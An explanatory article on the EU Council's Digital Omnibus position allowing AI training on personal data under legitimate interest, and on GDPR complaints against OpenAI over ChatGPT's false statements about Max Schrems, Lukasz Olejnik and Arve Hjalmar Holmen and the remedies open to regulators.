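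Member states' ambassadors agreed on the Council's position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that Article 88bis would allow a company to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating an AI system or model. The company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, because legitimate interest as a legal basis requires it. Sensitive data, such as health data, could be in a training set only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

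The Council also left the definition of personal data unchanged but added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. A developer that buys training data in this form could therefore fall outside the GDPR, but the law would apply again if the data were passed to someone who can identify those people.

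The Council's text on AI training differs most from the Commission's on the right to object. Under the Commission's version, a company could not refuse an objection. The Council refers instead to the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR, under which people must give reasons based on their own situation and the company can refuse on compelling grounds that override theirs. The September draft lacked even this reference. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, complained that the draft had also dropped the Commission's specific protections on children, data minimisation and transparency. The GDPR's general rules on all three would still apply, but a company would have more room to decide what they require.

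noyb calls the Council's version a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group argues that AI companies' commercial interests would automatically prevail, even over people who had never been their customers and over data entered decades ago. It adds that the safeguards change nothing, because the articles the Council refers to already apply to all processing. The point about the safeguards is correct. The claim that AI processing would be automatically lawful is hard to reconcile with Cornelißen's account, in which the balancing test survives. ETUCE makes a more careful version of the argument: by singling out AI, the article could create a presumption that such processing is valuable to society, and so tilt the balance before anyone weighs the facts. How far it did so would depend on the courts.

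*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected on other grounds, saying the article would break with the GDPR's technological neutrality. Meyer had cited the same principle in September 2024 as the reason the law already covered AI. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify any use of real data. noyb attributes the Council's decision partly to German support, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against the position, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's main complaints were about other parts of the package, such as trade secrets, so its vote does not mean that it opposed AI training. noyb's *KI* (2026) describes German proposals that would have given AI companies more freedom than the Irish draft did.

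One argument for the change is legal certainty. Companies already rely on legitimate interest, and Cornelißen notes that the new article would make this contested practice more legally secure. The other argument is economic. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister, as saying the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". noyb expects the opposite, because most European companies lack both the data and the capital to compete with the American giants. A rule that lets every company use the data it already holds does help those that hold the most, though a European start-up that trains on public web pages would also gain from clearer law.

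Parliament's two lead negotiators are divided. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said at a consumer group's event that she would not compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. She would also bring European data into trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least have to pay for it. In June 2026 Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights. Other members then tabled more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and talks with the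 Council cannot begin until it does.

Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reported on 26 November that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, some of whom would apply the new rule, opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry. The question also compares the proposal with a consent requirement, which the GDPR does not currently impose on companies with a valid legitimate interest.

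## False statements about people and the rights to correct and erase them

A chatbot can make false statements about people even if its developer has a legal basis for using all of its training data. On 29 April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a person noyb described only as a public figure. Meyer (2024) reported the same day in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’* that the person was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, who had confirmed it to him.

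### The wrong date of birth

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave users a wrong birthday for Schrems instead of telling them it did not have the information. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and to show him the data it held on him.

OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. This refusal concerns the rights to rectification and erasure in Articles 16 and 17 of the GDPR and the accuracy principle in Article 5. The company could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would suppress everything about him, a public figure, including accurate information. Meyer left this out and wrote that OpenAI had called it impossible to stop ChatGPT from generating the wrong date.

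Schrems's request for his data falls under Article 15, which also entitles people to any available information about its source. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen reports that he received only his account information and nothing from the training data. Without the source, he could not tell whether ChatGPT had picked up a mistake from a web page or made up the date.

Lukasz Olejnik, a Polish cybersecurity researcher, had filed a similar complaint in Poland in August 2023. He told Meyer he was "happy that others also feel legitimate concerns about technical-legal circumstances". ChatGPT had given the wrong title and date for one of his papers and credited him with several others he had not written. In *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data*, his lawyer, Gawronski (2023), quoted OpenAI's replies. The company explained that ChatGPT predicts the next most likely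 word, which "may also not be the most accurate one". It said it could not change the statement but could stop ChatGPT from generating Olejnik's name at all. The only data sources it mentioned were public ones "such as the Internet" and third parties it had vetted.

### Meyer's three reasons for believing OpenAI

Meyer thought OpenAI's account of its limits "sounds about right". He wrote that chatbots just predict likely words and have no concept of truth, that the way training data influences their answers is "super-opaque", and that one cannot simply delete information from a trained model. He was broadly right on all three points, but these limits are a weaker excuse for OpenAI than they seem.

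A model that predicts words can still reproduce real data. The Pythia models, for example, completed email addresses from their training data. Staufer found that models memorise more about people who are prominent on the web, so a model is more likely to hold real data about Schrems than about a private citizen. The wrong birthday generated for him could therefore be a memorised error or an invention. A chatbot that predicts words can also be trained to leave some questions unanswered. A model trained to respond that it had no birthday for him would not have produced a false one.

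The point about opacity applies to what happens inside the model. Simone Stumpf, a professor of responsible and interactive AI at the University of Glasgow, says in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that even people who develop these systems often do not know why the systems produce a particular piece of information. But the training text is easier to examine. Subramani and colleagues searched the whole of the Pile for contact details. A company that has kept its training text could search it for a name, although commercial training sets can be far larger and the search would also find namesakes. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that companies can clearly keep records of the training data they use. Opacity may explain why OpenAI could not say what led ChatGPT to the wrong date, but not why it could not say what its training data contained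 about Schrems.

Meyer's third point, that models cannot simply forget, is true in that deleting a page from the training set does not change the finished model. A developer can retrain the model from scratch without the page, but that is a very expensive way to remove one date. Researchers are trying to develop a cheaper method, called machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. One approach is to train the model further so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted text.

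It is hard to prove that the data has gone. A model might not give a birthday when asked directly but still produce it when given the text that preceded it in the training data. Unlearning is also poorly suited to invented facts. If ChatGPT made up Schrems's birthday, there may be no memorised date to remove, and a model that holds less information about him might invent more.

### Changing the model, blocking an answer and looking facts up

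OpenAI could respond to a request like Schrems's by changing the model, blocking certain output, or having ChatGPT look up the facts before it answers. The table gives one reading of how far each option could meet a request under the GDPR, and a court or regulator could disagree.

| Method | Request to correct (Article 16) | Request to erase (Article 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model without the data | Only if the new model gives the right answer or none | Yes, for data that came from the training set |
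| Train the existing model further | Possibly, if the correction holds however users phrase the question | Possibly, but hard to prove |
| Block the output | No, because users get no correct answer in place of the false one | Probably not, if the model still holds the data |
| Look the facts up when answering | Often in practice, if the search runs and its sources are right | No, because the model stays the same |

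Gawronski argues that blocking Olejnik's name was a restriction of processing under Article 18, which Olejnik had not requested, rather than correction or erasure. His reason is that OpenAI kept the data and only stopped showing it to users. He writes that OpenAI had already imposed the block, but in the email he quotes, the company only offers to impose it. The group noyb likewise argues in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shares.

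This argument is strong for memorised data, such as a real phone number, because someone may find a way around the block. It is weaker for a false statement that ChatGPT generates afresh each time. If the model doesn't store the falsehood, there may be nothing left to erase once the answer is blocked.

### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen said what scared him most was that someone could read it and believe it.

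On 20 March 2025 noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved by adding web search. noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but points out that the false information may still be in the model and that OpenAI uses people's conversations for training by default. noyb believes that only retraining the whole model would make erasure certain.

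noyb also told the BBC that Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and had received "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". It acknowledged that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer about his children. The variety suggests that ChatGPT was inventing stories rather than repeating one false record. If so, deleting the murder story would not have prevented the next invention, and web search, which gives the model real text to work from, was probably the more useful fix. It is less certain to help people about whom the web has little to offer.

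### Whether the technology has to follow the law

noyb argues that a system which cannot produce accurate and transparent results should not generate data about individuals at all. As de Graaf put it, "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." Meyer reported this argument without endorsing it. The European task force on ChatGPT took a similar view a month later when it refused to accept technical impossibility as an excuse.

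Article 5 of the GDPR requires only reasonable steps against inaccurate data, and accuracy depends on the purpose for which a company uses the data. noyb's position, read literally, is stricter and would stop chatbots from discussing named people until they no longer made mistakes. Gawronski accepted that the accuracy principle is not absolute, although he was arguing against OpenAI. He cited legal commentary under which a company does not have to search systematically for errors but must react when someone reports one. That standard would still count against OpenAI, because both Olejnik and Schrems had reported specific errors.

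OpenAI attributes ChatGPT's errors to the way the model predicts words. This comes close to arguing that a chatbot's output is only probable text and not a record of anyone. But in the emails to Olejnik that Gawronski quotes, OpenAI uses the point to explain why it cannot make corrections, not to deny that the output is personal data. Such a denial would be hard to defend. *Generative AI and Data Protection* argues that a model processes personal data when it produces information about a real person, whether or not the information is correct.

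In 2013, as datenschutz notizen recounts, Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion when it ruled against Google over autocomplete suggestions that linked a man's name with negative words. The suggestions infringed his rights even though they reflected what people often searched for and were not presented as facts. Google had to correct suggestions it knew to be false, but did not have to filter them in advance. The case concerned personality rights, which protect a person's reputation and identity, and predates the GDPR, so it is an analogy and not a binding precedent on data protection.

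The American lawyer JD Harriman raised a related defence in Fortune's article about Holmen, *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025). He asks whether people should believe that a statement by an AI is a fact, and notes that ChatGPT gave the story only to Holmen. These are serious obstacles to a defamation claim in the United States, but they matter much less under the GDPR. Its accuracy principle applies even if nobody else sees or believes the data, which is why noyb could complain about something as harmless as a wrong birthday.

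OpenAI also says that it warns people. It told Olejnik that ChatGPT's interface and terms of use alert users to possible errors, and it offered to block his name. The best legal argument for relying on warnings is that the accuracy required depends on a tool's purpose, so a tool for drafting text needs less accuracy than a credit register. That argument is weaker when people use ChatGPT to look someone up, and OpenAI has added web search partly to make such answers more accurate. Kleanthi Sardeli, another lawyer at noyb, replied that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away". The task force also considered warnings insufficient on their own.

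### What the authorities have done

Poland's data protection authority, UODO, has had the longest time to decide. In *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (September 2023), UODO announced that it was handling Olejnik's complaint and expected a difficult case. Its deputy president, Jakub Groszkowski, said the allegations raised doubts about OpenAI's whole approach to European data protection principles. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) noted that UODO had still not ruled eighteen months later. In May 2025 UODO's president said a decision would come within weeks, according to Newman's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (2025). No decision had become public by early December 2026.

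A Polish ruling against OpenAI would now face the objection that defeated the Garante. Olejnik complained before Ireland became the company's lead regulator, but under the European Data Protection Board's 2019 opinion, an unfinished case passes to the new lead authority. Gawronski had anticipated part of this problem, arguing that the one-stop shop did not apply because OpenAI's American company made the real decisions about data. He cited a 2019 French decision that had treated Google the same way.

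Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. In Holmen's complaint, noyb (2025) named OpenAI's company in San Francisco as the respondent, not its Irish subsidiary. That could help keep the case in Norway if Datatilsynet accepts that the American company is responsible. No Norwegian decision is publicly known.

The Austrian complaint came two months after Ireland took over as lead regulator, and noyb expected the authorities to handle it through EU cooperation. That would give the main role to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which has no known formal inquiry into OpenAI. The complaint's progress is unclear.

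Meyer had warned that "the wheels of GDPR justice are slow to turn". He thought it "quite possible" that regulators would eventually make OpenAI restrict its models' statements about Europeans, and that they might also require it to correct errors in the training data. More than two and a half years later, OpenAI itself has made or offered the known changes relevant to these complaints, which are blocking names and searching the web. Correcting the training data would help if ChatGPT had learned Schrems's wrong birthday from a web page, but not if it had made the date up.
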